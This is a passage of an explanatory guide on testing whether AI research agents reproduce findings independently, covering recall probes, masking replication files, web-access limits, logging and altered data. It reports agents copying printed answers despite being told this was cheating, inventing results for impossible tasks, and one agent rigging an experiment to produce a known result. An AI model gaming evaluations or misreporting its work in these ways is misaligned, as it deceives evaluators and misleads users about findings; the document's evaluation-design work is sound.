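| o3 | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 6% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 7–8% | 23% |

GPT-5 scored 18% with code and about 2% without it, so very little of its score can have come from guessing or recall. o3 scored 16% with code and 8% without it, so up to half of its score could come from tasks it can also answer without computing anything. An evaluator would want to look at those tasks before crediting o3 with working them out, although the scores don't show that o3 guessed in the real test, where the instructions forbade it.

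The forced guesses don't separate recall from general knowledge. An agent that knows the typical mass of a black hole can guess close to the right answer without having seen the paper. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the low rates are weak evidence of what a current model could recall from the same papers.

The last column of the table comes from a run in which the team left the answers in the papers. Ye and colleagues say that certain agents gained 15 to 20 points or more by copying the printed values instead of computing them. In their published scores, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained that much, rising from 19% to 46%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini gained 7 to 9 points, and the other three models did slightly worse. The scores with the answers visible come from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

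The agents copied, often after several failed attempts at the task, even though their instructions called it cheating. An agent that submits a printed number when it gets stuck might also submit one it remembers, even if told not to.

### When the model is allowed to say "unknown"

A much larger test used a recall prompt instead of forced guesses. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 the data, the paper and one central claim from each of 180 studies in psychology, economics and political science. For some studies, the original data were missing, so the agent received data from a later replication. All the papers came out between 2009 and 2018, so any of them could have been in the model's training data.

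The agent analysed each study five times, and the team averaged the results. For 11 studies it never produced a usable effect size. In the other 169, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time. Its effect size fell within ±0.05 of the original in 24% of studies and within ±0.20 in 50%.

The 80% agreement rate is much weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the agent was given each study's own finding, including its direction. An agent that replied "same conclusion as original study" every time, without opening the data, would have scored 100%. If anything, the 20% of studies where the agent didn't confirm the claim are better evidence that it was looking at the data.

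To test for recall, Holtdirk and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 the reference and the claim without the data. They asked whether it knew the paper and what the finding, main test statistic and sample size were. They planned to flag a study as possibly contaminated if the recalled effect came within ±0.05 of the published one. The model said it knew 14 of the 180 papers, but none of the effects it recalled came within even ±0.20.

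If the model had guessed for all 180 studies, luck alone would have produced about 13 matches, so zero would be very surprising. It had none because the prompt told it not to guess and to write "unknown" for anything it didn't know. The test therefore measured only what the model reported remembering. Even for the 14 papers it reported knowing, random guesses would put about four within ±0.20, with about a 1% chance of none, so the model probably gave no usable number for many of them.

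The recall test therefore doesn't show how much of the 24% the model could have reached without data. Requiring the model to guess on the same claims would show this. Without those guesses, the best comparison is the table of guessing rates above, where even a strong forecaster gets 17%. If the table's assumptions are roughly right for these studies, guessing alone is unlikely to explain the 24%. The published recall results also cover only Opus 4.7, although the team ran the main test on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 as well, and those models recovered more of the effects (34% and 31%).

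The team also varied how much of the paper the agent could read. The agent recovered 24% of the effects within ±0.05 with the full paper, 24% without the methods section, and 22% with only the abstract. If it had mostly copied its numbers from the results section, the rate should have dropped sharply when that section was removed. The model could still have recalled the effects, though, because removing text from the prompt doesn't remove what the model remembers, and the prompt always included the paper's title.

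The studies with replication data are more informative about recall. An agent that reported remembered figures would match the original paper equally often whether it had the original data or the replication data. This agent matched more often with the original data. For 82 of the studies, most of which had original data, it recovered 40% of the effects within ±0.05, or about 33. That leaves about 8 matches among the other 87 studies, or 9%, which is close to what chance would produce. The two groups may differ in other ways, but this pattern is hard to explain if the agent was mainly repeating what it remembered.

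### Why the estimates resembled the originals more than the human reanalyses

Human analysts had already reanalysed those 82 studies, so Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the agent with both the original papers and the humans. Its estimates correlated at 0.46 with the original effects and only 0.11 with the average human reanalysis. Recall would produce this pattern, because the model could have seen the original papers years ago, whereas the journal article on the human reanalyses appeared only in 2026.

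The instructions are another possible cause. The team told the agent to let the paper's methods section guide its choice of sample, variables and model. The human analysts could also read the paper, but they could choose their own defensible approach. An agent that follows the original method will tend to get the original answer even if it doesn't remember it.

However, removing the methods section hardly changed how often the agent recovered the effect, at least across all 180 studies. The team suggests that the claim and the dataset's structure may have been enough to lead the agent to one plausible analysis. If the file has one earnings variable and one column marking who got a voucher, most analysts would start with the same regression. The agent may have stopped at the obvious analysis, which was often the one in the original study, while the human analysts explored alternatives.

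The agent could also see the reported results in the main test. Even without copying them, it might have kept looking for a mistake when its estimate was far from the reported one and stopped when the two were close.

Part of the gap between the two correlations may be statistical. The humans came within ±0.20 of the original effect in 66% of the studies and the agent in 65%, so the human estimates weren't generally further from the originals than the agent's. A few studies with very large disagreements could have lowered the correlation with the humans to 0.11. With only 82 studies, the 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at roughly 0.27 to 0.62 for the correlation with the originals and −0.11 to 0.32 for the correlation with the humans.

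The team could narrow this down by calculating the same two correlations for the abstract-only runs. If the agent's estimates still resembled the originals, neither the methods section nor the printed results could be the main cause. Repeating the comparison on papers published after the model's training cutoff would then show whether the resemblance depends on recall.

### Recall that the agent doesn't mention

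Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with experts on six published analyses of circuits, which are groups of components inside a language model that together carry out a task. The agent described what each component did, and a second model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the categories in the experts' paper. The agent's descriptions agreed fairly well with the experts' but rarely matched them perfectly.

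A much simpler one-shot baseline did about as well as the agent. In it, Claude Opus 4.1 described each component from a fixed set of experimental results and could not run further experiments. The agent's own experiments therefore added little to its measured agreement with the experts. The baseline still had data, so its success doesn't show whether the agreement came from those initial results or from what the model already knew.

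Guessing was also fairly easy, because the experts sorted the components into only two to seven categories per task in their papers. In one task, a model has to keep track of which object is in which box. The experts put 40 of the 64 components in the category for fetching the right object. An agent that put every component in that category would agree with the experts on 63% of them.

For the closed-book probe, the team gave Claude a circuit's name and one example sentence, then asked which components the circuit contained and what each did. Claude recalled the published analysis of the sentence about Mary and John, though it never said so during the actual runs. GPT-5 also recalled parts of that analysis. A grader that can recall the published answer may read it into a vague description, so the evaluator should probe the grading model as well as the agent.

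The box task gave a different result. Each of the several times the team asked, Claude said that it didn't recognise the task and couldn't report the paper's findings. It then often described a mechanism broadly like the published one. This may have been an informed guess, since finding the right box and copying its contents is an obvious way to do the task, or a memory that Claude couldn't connect to a source. In either case, a recall test that ended at "I don't know this paper" would have missed Claude's description of the mechanism.

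A model that knows the answer doesn't necessarily use it. On the task that Claude had memorised, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions. When the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, both the agent and the one-shot system became much less accurate, so they must have relied considerably on the experimental evidence. When the proportion was lower, their accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible.

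### Searching the training data

In principle, an evaluator could search the training data for the paper instead of asking the agent questions. The simplest method is to look for overlapping text, for example by counting how many 13-word sequences from the paper also occur in the data. Anyone can do this for Olmo, a family of language models whose developers have released the complete training data. Most companies keep their training data private, so only they can search it.

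Overlap searches miss text that gives the same content in different words. A blog post saying that the vouchers "lifted pay by about a seventh of a standard deviation" would give away the economist's result without sharing a long phrase with the paper. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for reworded versions of problems from programming tests. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in one test and for all of them in another. When they applied the filters that AI developers have described in their own publications, the most effective one removed 6.5% of the reworded duplicates.

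Filtering can miss exact copies as well. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of a set of logic puzzles word for word in Olmo 3's training data. The Olmo team had filtered that data and used the puzzles to evaluate the model, and has since corrected the error. A company's statement that it filtered its training data is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a particular result.

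An evaluator testing a closed model could still search Olmo's training data as a rough proxy, because developers draw on much of the same public web. Finding the voucher result there would be a warning that the closed model may have seen it too. A failed search would be little evidence that it hadn't, since the closed model's training data may include many texts that Olmo's doesn't.

### Inferring what was in the training data

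*Membership inference* means trying to infer from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Most methods measure how well the model predicts the text, on the assumption that models predict text they were trained on better than other text. Researchers usually score these methods by AUC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

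Recent tests suggest that these methods are close to useless for research papers. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on Olmo 2 models, where they could check the true answer. The best method reached an average AUC of 0.68. The more effective methods averaged 0.50 on academic papers, which is no better than chance, and 0.86 on collections of maths problems written for training and testing models. A good result on such problems therefore doesn't show that a method works on papers.

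*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took a saved copy of a model from partway through training and compared texts the model had already processed with texts that came later in the same shuffled data. This comparison is fair because the two groups differ only in whether the model had seen them. On the Pythia models tested, none of six published methods for telling the two groups apart did significantly better than chance.

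Earlier tests looked more impressive because they used old Wikipedia articles as the texts a model had seen and new articles as the texts it hadn't. *CheckMIABench* describes a word-counting program that didn't use the language model, yet identified 94.7% of the old articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the new ones, far better than the best membership method on the same articles. The program was detecting how old the writing was. An evaluator who compares a model's familiarity with 2023 and 2026 economics papers could also mistake the age of the writing for evidence that the model had seen it.

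Most of these methods also need the probability that the model assigned to each word, which companies often don't reveal to outsiders. The two methods in Shi and colleagues' comparison that only ask the model questions averaged 0.49. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) presents a newer method of this sort, but it too acknowledges that signs of membership are hard to isolate in models trained on so much text. Stronger methods require training many comparison models, which few evaluators could afford.

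Even a perfect method for detecting whether the economist's paper was in the training data wouldn't show whether the model can recall 0.14. The model could have been trained on the paper without retaining the figure, or could have learned it from a news story instead.

### Marker strings

Test creators can also put a marker, often called a canary string, in their files. This unique sequence of characters lets model developers find the files and leave them out of training. If a model can later reproduce the string, its training data must have contained some document that included it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents discriminate, has a 28-character marker. Its maintainers search everything a tested agent writes for exact copies, then for near copies with a changed or missing character.

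Markers don't reliably keep files out of training. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the marker from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. This doesn't prove that they trained on the test questions, because they could have learned the marker from online discussions that quote it.

Ordinary research papers have no marker, so the method can't help with the voucher study. It is more useful for an unpublished analysis, because the evaluator can put a different string in each copy before sharing it and later ask new models to complete the strings. A correct completion would show which copy had leaked. The analysis may have leaked even if the models fail, since they could have learned the findings without the string.

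### Why a failed probe does not prove ignorance

A closed-book probe gives the model a title or a description. During the real run, the agent also sees the data file, with its column names and odd codes, and perhaps some of the original code. Any of these could prompt the agent to recall something that the title or description did not.

The agents in *ReproBAIT* seem to have recalled details during their runs. The agent had the full paper in 14 of the 24 runs with possible recall and only the abstract in the other 10. For the tool involved in most of these runs, *ReproBAIT* also compared the agents' code with the original. When Claude Opus 5 had only the abstract, an average of 6.3% of its code was in passages that matched the original for at least 25 tokens (words or symbols) in a row. Some of that may be standard code that any programmer would write, but most of the other agents had much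 less matching code. Asking the agents about the paper's findings would not have tested for this kind of memory.

Memory can also help an agent without supplying the answer. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that a model that can't recall an effect size may still interpret the task better, or write more suitable code, because it saw the study in training. The voucher agent might not remember 0.14 but might still cut the sample at age 57 because the economist did. Asking agents to identify the study can miss this kind of help too. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that agents could rarely name a paper from its anonymised data and code, and notes that this doesn't rule out partial exposure in training.

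The evaluator can strengthen the probe by repeating it with more cues. After the title, the model gets the codebook and column names, and then any original code that the agent will receive, still without the data or a way to run anything. Column names can help the model guess, so a better answer at this stage doesn't prove recall. It is much stronger evidence of recall if the model produces a detail that these files don't contain, such as the standard error or the number of people left after exclusions.

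It also helps to know how often the probe detects a result that the model can recall. The evaluator can estimate this by trying the probe on studies that the model must have seen, such as famous papers from well before its cutoff. Suppose there was a 50% chance beforehand that the model could recall the voucher result. If the probe detects 60% of the results that a model can recall and never raises a false alarm, a negative result lowers that chance to 29%. If it detects only 30%, the chance is still 41%. Recall of a little-known voucher study is likely to be harder to detect than recall of a famous paper, so the true chance of recall would probably be higher than these estimates.

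## Controlling and recording what the agent reads

A closed-book probe tests what the model can produce on its own. In the real test, the agent also reads files and perhaps web pages, any of which could contain the economist's result. Before the run, the evaluator must remove the result from the files and decide how much of the web the agent can reach. Neither precaution is fully reliable, so the evaluator also needs a record of everything the agent reads.

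### Taking the result out of the files

Economists often publish a replication package, a folder of data, code and documentation that lets other people rerun the analysis. The voucher package probably contains the result in several places, most obviously the paper's abstract, tables, figures and conclusion. A comment in the code may also read "main effect, should be 0.14", and a notebook may still show the output of its last run. A file name such as "fig2_vouchers_raise_pay" reveals the sign of the effect, and the paper's title may do the same. If the folder came from a code repository, its version history may preserve results that somebody deleted from the current files.

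The evaluator should also check the data file. If the economist saved a column of predicted earnings from the final regression, an agent could recover the estimate from it. Another column might mark the 3,412 people in the final sample. That column would reveal the economist's exclusions, though not the result, so the evaluator should remove it if the test is whether the agent's method was independent of the economist's.

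*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* describes masking on a larger scale. Its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. In a typical task, the agent must report one coefficient to three decimal places. Three research assistants screened the packages by hand and removed titles, author names, saved results and preregistrations (the plans that researchers file before a study). The team then gave Claude Code the original papers and had it look for anything the assistants had missed. It found author names in folder paths, links to personal repositories and revealing file names.

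An evaluator can use the same two passes to look for results. The second pass needs a checker, either a person or a model, that has the answer and has no contact with the agent under test. The checker should search for 0.14, the standard error, the sample size, and sentences that describe the finding.

Afterwards the evaluator should run the economist's code on the masked folder and confirm that it still produces 0.14, because renaming files can break an analysis. This may have affected one result in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, which also tested its two agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 28 social-science packages from an older benchmark, CORE-Bench. Both agents got every task right when titles and author names were visible. With the names removed, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%.

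The team concluded that visible names let agents retrieve or infer answers without doing the analysis. That may be right, but Codex also went from completing every task to failing on 16.7% of them because of errors it couldn't fix, and a missing author name shouldn't stop a program from running. Either Codex had previously filled in answers when the code failed, or the masking broke some of the code. Running the original code on the masked packages would help show which happened.

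To test whether the masking on SocSci-Repro-Bench had worked, the team asked the agents to name each paper. Claude Code gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for 6 of the 54 papers, and the correct title for 10. Codex identified none and mostly answered "unknown". An evaluator who repeats this check should score the identified papers separately to see whether the agent does better on them.

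### What changes when the agent has the paper

Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1% on the masked packages, which included the original code. When the team added the original papers, the scores rose to 94.5% and 65.4% respectively, which looks like a small benefit.

But ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because the package lacked the necessary data, and the correct answer was "No Data". Each agent attempted each of these tasks three times. Without the papers, both agents recognised the problem every time. With the papers, Claude Code gave a wrong answer in 11 of its 30 attempts and Codex in 3. According to the team, the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. (The agents in *ReplicationBench* also copied printed values when they got stuck.) When the team told the agents to look for results that matched the paper, Codex's accuracy on the impossible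 tasks fell to 60%, while Claude Code's was 70%.

An average over all 221 tasks hides this problem almost completely. An evaluator can expose it by deliberately including a few impossible tasks. For example, the evaluator could delete the hours variable from the voucher test's data, then ask for the effect on hours worked as well as on earnings. An agent that reports an effect on hours must have invented it or obtained it from another source.

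### How much of the expert's work to hand over

Even after removing the results, an evaluator has to decide how much of the economist's method the agent should see. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) varied this amount in *From Reproduction to Replication*. They deleted between one and five functions at a time from the code behind four machine-learning papers and removed all numerical results from the papers' text. The agent had to rewrite the missing functions, run the experiment and report results within 5% of those from the original code. The best agent passed 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most agents almost never passed.

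The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and current agents would surely do better. But newer models won't remove a weakness in the test's design. Kim and colleagues found that agents could often infer what a missing function did from the code around it. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the time when it could read the paper and 34.1% when it couldn't. If the economist's code calls a function named "drop_over_57" and the evaluator deletes only the body of that function, the agent can still infer from the name what to write.

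Kohler and colleagues removed all the code and gave their agents the data, a description of the methods and blank copies of the paper's tables to fill in. A language model wrote the description from the full paper, with instructions to leave out coefficients, significance stars and anything about the direction or size of an effect. The team then checked the table descriptions for numerals. That check catches "0.14" but would miss a caption like "Vouchers raise earnings", so a person or a second model should also read the description for wording that reveals the direction of an effect.

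The instructions also asked for details such as sample sizes. An agent that knows the final sample had 3,412 people can keep adjusting its exclusions until it gets the same number. This is acceptable when testing only whether the agent reached the conclusion independently, but it would invalidate a test of whether it chose its method independently.

The agents' prompt also included the paper's title, which makes it easier for a model to recall the study. To check for recall, Kohler and colleagues compared the agents' grades on five papers from before the models' cutoff and five from after it, and found no significant difference. With so few papers, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

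In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) hid much less from the agent. Their test, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, the agent has to recreate one figure by running its own version of the experiment within an hour. Gemini 2.5 Pro located the figure and blacked it out. The team then inspected every task by hand and discarded those where too much of the figure was still visible. The agent could still read the figure's caption and the rest of the paper, and it could use the internet.

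This suited their study of how well agents carry out a replication, but it is too weak for a test of independence, because a paper's text usually describes what its figures show. An agent could also download the original figure and read the numbers off it. Falck and colleagues mentioned that risk and relied on a judge, a second agent with access to the full record of the run, to detect it.

An agent that knows the expected result can also build an experiment that is bound to produce it. One of the papers in Replica showed that an AI system could learn skills by exploring and then use them on new crafting tasks. In Claude Opus 4.8's best run, the agent skipped the exploration and wrote the skill library itself, including skills that solved the new tasks. It copied no numbers, so a search for copied text would not have caught this.

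### When a search turns up the answer

Masking can't stop an agent with web access from finding the answer online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, using three search agents from Perplexity and three question sets whose answers are on the web. They checked the address of every source the agents retrieved and flagged those that seemed to be copies of the question set on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site. The agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 2 to 4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

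The study's summary gives about 3%, which fits Humanity's Last Exam best, but pooling all the agents and question sets gives about 2%. The method for finding copies was crude. For Humanity's Last Exam, it looked for Hugging Face addresses containing "hle", so it would miss a copy under another name and wrongly flag a dataset with "athletes" in its address.

Agents might do better on the flagged questions because those questions are easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the agents on the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is good evidence that the copies had helped. Even if the drop was 15 percentage points, it would lower the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point, because it affected 3.4% of the questions.

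Wang and colleagues looked for leaks on more kinds of site, using medical questions. They report that contamination can raise an agent's score by up to 4%. That figure comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It appears to be based on the mildest of their three types of contamination, in which a search returns a link to a site that may host the test. The agent, Tongyi Deep Research, scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 where its searches returned no such link.

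This is weak evidence of a 4-point inflation. The agent found an actual answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, so copying could have added at most 2 points. It scored 29.2% on the 72 questions where a suspicious link appeared, 8 points higher than on the other 77, but with groups this small the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. On two of the other five question sets, the agent did worse when such links appeared.

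MedMCQA, a larger question set in the same study, gives better evidence. The agent found leaked answers to 507 of the 2,089 questions and got about 95% of those right, compared with about 85% of the rest. If the two groups of questions were equally difficult, the leaked answers added roughly 2.5 points to the overall score.

The risk in the voucher study is probably much higher than any of these rates, because an agent that searches for the name of the survey is likely to find the economist's paper on the first page of results. The closest comparison comes from Wang and colleagues' results for Valyu Deep Research, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. It found leaked answers for none of 100 medical exam questions, but for 78% of questions that came from articles in PubMed.

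### Limiting what the agent can reach

The evaluator can allow more or less of the web, and each setting has a cost.

| Setting | How the answer can still arrive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Supplied files, or the model's memory | The agent can't look up documentation or related research |
| Blocked sites | Copies and summaries on other sites | Someone has to find the sites, and blocking them also removes useful pages |
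| Date filter | Pages with missing or misleading dates | The agent loses legitimate material published later |
| Fixed document collection | Any document with the answer that the evaluator missed | Collecting and checking the documents takes a lot of work |
| Open search with a full log | Anything on the web | The evaluator has to search the log and discard contaminated runs |

Cutting off the network is the simplest option for the voucher study, since the agent mainly needs the data. The evaluator can put the survey's codebook and the manuals for the statistical software in the folder. The block has to cover the agent's code as well as its search tool, because a line of code can fetch a web page. It may also need to cover software installation. The agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench could install packages, and a package can include datasets and worked examples.

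Blocking sites works best when the evaluator knows where the answer is. For the voucher paper, those places are the journal, the working-paper series, the economist's homepage and the data archive. But copies are easy to miss. The owners of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA require people to request access on Hugging Face, but other users had posted open copies there, and some of those users had removed the marker strings.

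A date filter limits search results to pages from before a chosen day. Han and colleagues set Perplexity's filter to the day before each question set came out. The agents scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA than with unrestricted search, though still much higher than with no search. Later pages had therefore helped them, either by leaking answers or by providing useful information. Perplexity told the team that the filter depends on the dates stored with each page and may let through pages that have none.

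Correct dates can mislead too. If the economist created a project page in 2021 and added the result two years later, the page may still carry the 2021 date. The cutoff date should come before the earliest public trace of the result, not just before the journal's publication date. Searching for the paper's title and a distinctive sentence from its abstract is a useful test of the filter before the run. If either search returns the paper, the filter has failed.

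A fixed document collection replaces the web with documents that the evaluator has chosen. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides one for BrowseComp, a set of questions that require many searches to answer. It has 100,195 documents for 830 questions. Some documents contain the evidence for an answer, and others are distractors on related subjects. Every agent searches the same documents, so other researchers can repeat the test later even if the web has changed.

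Fourteen student annotators spent more than 400 hours building the collection, or about half an hour for each question they kept. The team dropped 436 of the original 1,266 questions, mostly because it couldn't collect or confirm the evidence for them. Scores also depend on which search tool the agent uses with the collection. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with an older keyword-based tool and 70.1% with a newer one that matches text by meaning.

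Other teams have since reused and extended the collection. *RIVO* (2026) describes a version with 130,401 documents that takes up about 1.8 GB, small enough to store on a laptop. *CORE* (2026) tested agents on the original collection and on questions adapted to ClimbMix, a set of about 553 million web documents that another group built for a different purpose.

To test independence, the evaluator would make sure that no document contains the answer, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues did. For the voucher study, a few hundred earlier papers on training programmes might be enough. But if the evaluator takes them from the economist's list of references, the agent learns which literature the economist considered relevant. A large independent collection like ClimbMix avoids this, but nobody can read its 553 million documents to check for leaks, so the evaluator has to rely on automated searches.

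Open search is the most realistic setting, because people will usually run research agents with web access. But it is worth using in a test of independence only if the evaluator has a complete log.

### What the log has to contain

For each search, the log should record the time, the query and the full list of results, including the short extracts under each link. An agent can read the economist's main finding in one of those extracts without opening the page. For each page the agent opens, the log should record the address and the text exactly as the agent received it, because the page may later change and search tools often return only part of a page. The log should also record every file the agent opens and every command it runs, with the command's complete output.

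The agent must not be able to edit the log, so the evaluator's software should write it to a separate machine. All network traffic should pass through a server that saves a copy. That way, the log also includes pages the agent fetches with its own code and pages read by any helper agents it starts. If a helper summarises a page for the main agent, the log must include both the page and the summary.

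Some commercial research agents don't let an evaluator record everything they read. Wang and colleagues found that these agents returned only a final report and a list of visited web addresses, without the searches they ran. An evaluator can use the list to show that an agent visited a page with the answer, but not to rule out that it read the answer in a search result.

### Searching the log for the answer

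Kohler and colleagues checked their logs in two stages. First, a program listed every file path and web address, sorted them into allowed and forbidden, and flagged commands that can download web pages. Then the model GPT-5.4-mini read the logs to look for other breaches, such as an agent opening the original code. The model raised too many alarms, so the team inspected the serious cases by hand and repeated any run with a real breach.

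In a separate check, the model searched the agents' code for results the agents had typed in instead of computing. It flagged 37 runs and considered 299 clean. The flagged runs had worse grades on average, so there was no sign that typing in results had improved the agents' scores.

An evaluator also needs to search the text the agent read. For the voucher study, the sample size and standard error are good first search terms, because 0.14 will appear in many unrelated tables. The search should also cover other ways of writing the result, including "14% of a standard deviation" and "a seventh of a standard deviation".

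A program can find near copies by measuring the longest run of characters that a page shares with the economist's abstract, as a fraction of the abstract's length. Wang and colleagues used this measure to find pages that contained a test question. The measure misses paraphrases, so they also had a model judge whether each page gave away the answer. On one question set, the model caught 83% of the leaks people had found, with no false alarms. That estimate rests on few cases, since the model flagged only ten steps on that set.

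Here is a short invented log from the voucher test, in which the agent had web access:

| Time | Action | What the agent received |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Opened the codebook | List of variables; 999,996 means "no answer" |
| 10:06 | Searched for how the survey codes earnings | Ten results; the extract under the third says the vouchers "lifted pay by about a seventh of a standard deviation" |
| 10:07 | Opened the first result, the survey's documentation | Definitions of the earnings variables |
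| 10:31 | Ran a regression on 4,120 people | Effect 0.11, standard error 0.034 |
| 10:44 | Dropped everyone over 57 and ran the regression again | Effect 0.14, standard error 0.037, 3,412 people |
| 10:46 | Submitted its conclusion | An effect of 0.14 |

The leak at 10:06 gives the number as "a seventh" (0.143), so a search for "0.14" misses it. That search finds nothing until 10:44, when the number appears in the output of the agent's own regression, which makes the run look clean. Searching for "a seventh" as well would find the leak. A list of visited addresses would also miss it, because the agent never opened the page it came from.

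The change at 10:44 makes the leak more serious. The agent had an estimate of 0.11, dropped 708 people and then got the published figure. It had read nothing that recommended an age limit of 57. It may have tried different samples until the effect came close to a seventh, remembered the economist's exclusion, or had a good reason that it didn't record. The evaluator can look for that reason in the agent's stated reasoning and code.

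### Searches that confirm what the model already knows

A log with no trace of the answer rules out retrieval, but the model may still have recalled the result. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) suggests that search agents rely heavily on what they already know. Without any tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, although the questions are supposed to require long searches.

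The researchers also traced where the main idea in each search query first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of these ideas came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a page it had retrieved. In the later rounds of a search, this share rose above 60%.

They then wrote 335 new questions that each depended on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people found the two sets about equally difficult. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that the agents finished many BrowseComp questions after very few searches but usually needed many more on the new questions.

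An evaluator can trace queries in the same way. Most ideas that come from the model are harmless, since any competent economist would search for "training vouchers earnings" without reading it somewhere first. But if the agent searches for "voucher study age 57" before any file or page has mentioned that age, the query is strong evidence of recall, even if the log contains no leaked page. A very short search that goes straight to the right source is weaker evidence, because the source may be easy to find.

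### Finding out whether a page made a difference

An agent may not have used a leaked page that appears in its log. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical questions. It answered 99 of the 100 correctly with search and 97 without, so it could have needed those pages for only a few of its answers. In *LiveBrowseComp*, when agents retrieved a document supporting the correct answer, they used it in their next three rounds of reasoning or in their final answer less than a third of the time.

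The direct test is to run the agent again without the page. *LiveBrowseComp* did this on a large scale with the fixed collection from BrowseComp-Plus, by removing every document that supported a correct answer. The agents could still search, but they found only irrelevant pages and distractors. The six models had answered an average of 26.1% of the questions without any tools, again counting the best of four attempts, but they answered only 6.2% with search and no supporting documents.

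The models therefore did worse with a useless search tool than with none. The researchers think the distractors led the agents away from answers they could give without searching. This makes a rerun harder to interpret. If the voucher agent stops reporting 0.14 once the evaluator removes a page, it may have learned the figure from that page, or it may have remembered the figure but reported it only because the page confirmed it. In both cases the agent's conclusion depended on access to the economist's answer, so it was not independent.

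Agents vary between runs even when nothing has changed, so a single rerun isn't enough. When Kohler and colleagues repeated their test on 20 papers, about half of the coefficients differed significantly from one run to another. The evaluator should save the state of the run just before the leak and continue from there many times, showing the agent the original search results in half of the continuations and the same results without the sentence about the vouchers in the other half.

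Suppose the agent reports 0.14 in 9 of 10 continuations with the sentence and 2 of 10 without it. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the sentence almost certainly influenced the conclusion. If the agent reports 0.14 about equally often in both groups, it probably didn't need the sentence, and the figure must have come from the data, memory or something else it read.

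## Changing the data to see whether the conclusion follows

Even if the voucher agent's log is clean, its 0.14 may have come from memory, because the survey and the economist's paper give the same answer. An evaluator can test for this by changing the survey data so that the correct answer differs from the published one. For example, the evaluator could lower the earnings of everyone who got a voucher until the economist's own code gives −0.05 SD. An agent that works from the data should then report about −0.05, while one that answers from memory will tend to keep reporting 0.14.

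A survey altered in this way is a *perturbed input*. It complements the closed-book probe, which can show that a model can give the answer without the data, but not whether the model still answers from memory when it has data to analyse.

### Early tests with altered rules

An early version of the idea changed the rules of a task instead of its data. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models eleven tasks, each in a familiar and an altered form. For example, the models added numbers in base 10 and in base 9, and judged chess openings with the knights and bishops in their usual places and then swapped. A model that had learned a general method should have done about equally well on both forms.

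The models consistently did worse on the altered tasks, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They still beat chance on most of the altered tasks, so they weren't simply reciting.

A model might also fail because it hasn't understood the change. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked easier questions about the same altered rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these questions correctly but still did worse on the full task. The altered task may also have been more difficult, which is harder to rule out. Base 11 needs an extra digit, for instance, and the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11.

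These results come from four models that are long out of date, but anyone who alters data still has to check that the model understood the task and that the altered version isn't harder than the original.

### What later tests found

Newer models follow altered facts well when the task is simple. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) made two versions of a football database, one with real facts and one with changed facts, such as players' citizenship and clubs' stadiums. They asked 214 questions about each version. GPT-5.4-Mini correctly answered every question that needed only one table, in both versions. When it had to combine tables, it got 95% right with the real facts and 85% with the altered ones. On the hardest questions, which also required steps such as counting or putting events in order, it got 77% right with the real facts and 58% with the altered ones.

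Wang and Liu read the models' explanations for the changed answers and found that many appealed to real-world knowledge instead of the table. But they didn't count how many wrong answers matched the real facts, so part of the gap may have another cause. They also tested only small models, which read the tables directly and could not run code. An agent that queries a table with a program has less opportunity to substitute a remembered value, because the program reads whatever is in the file.

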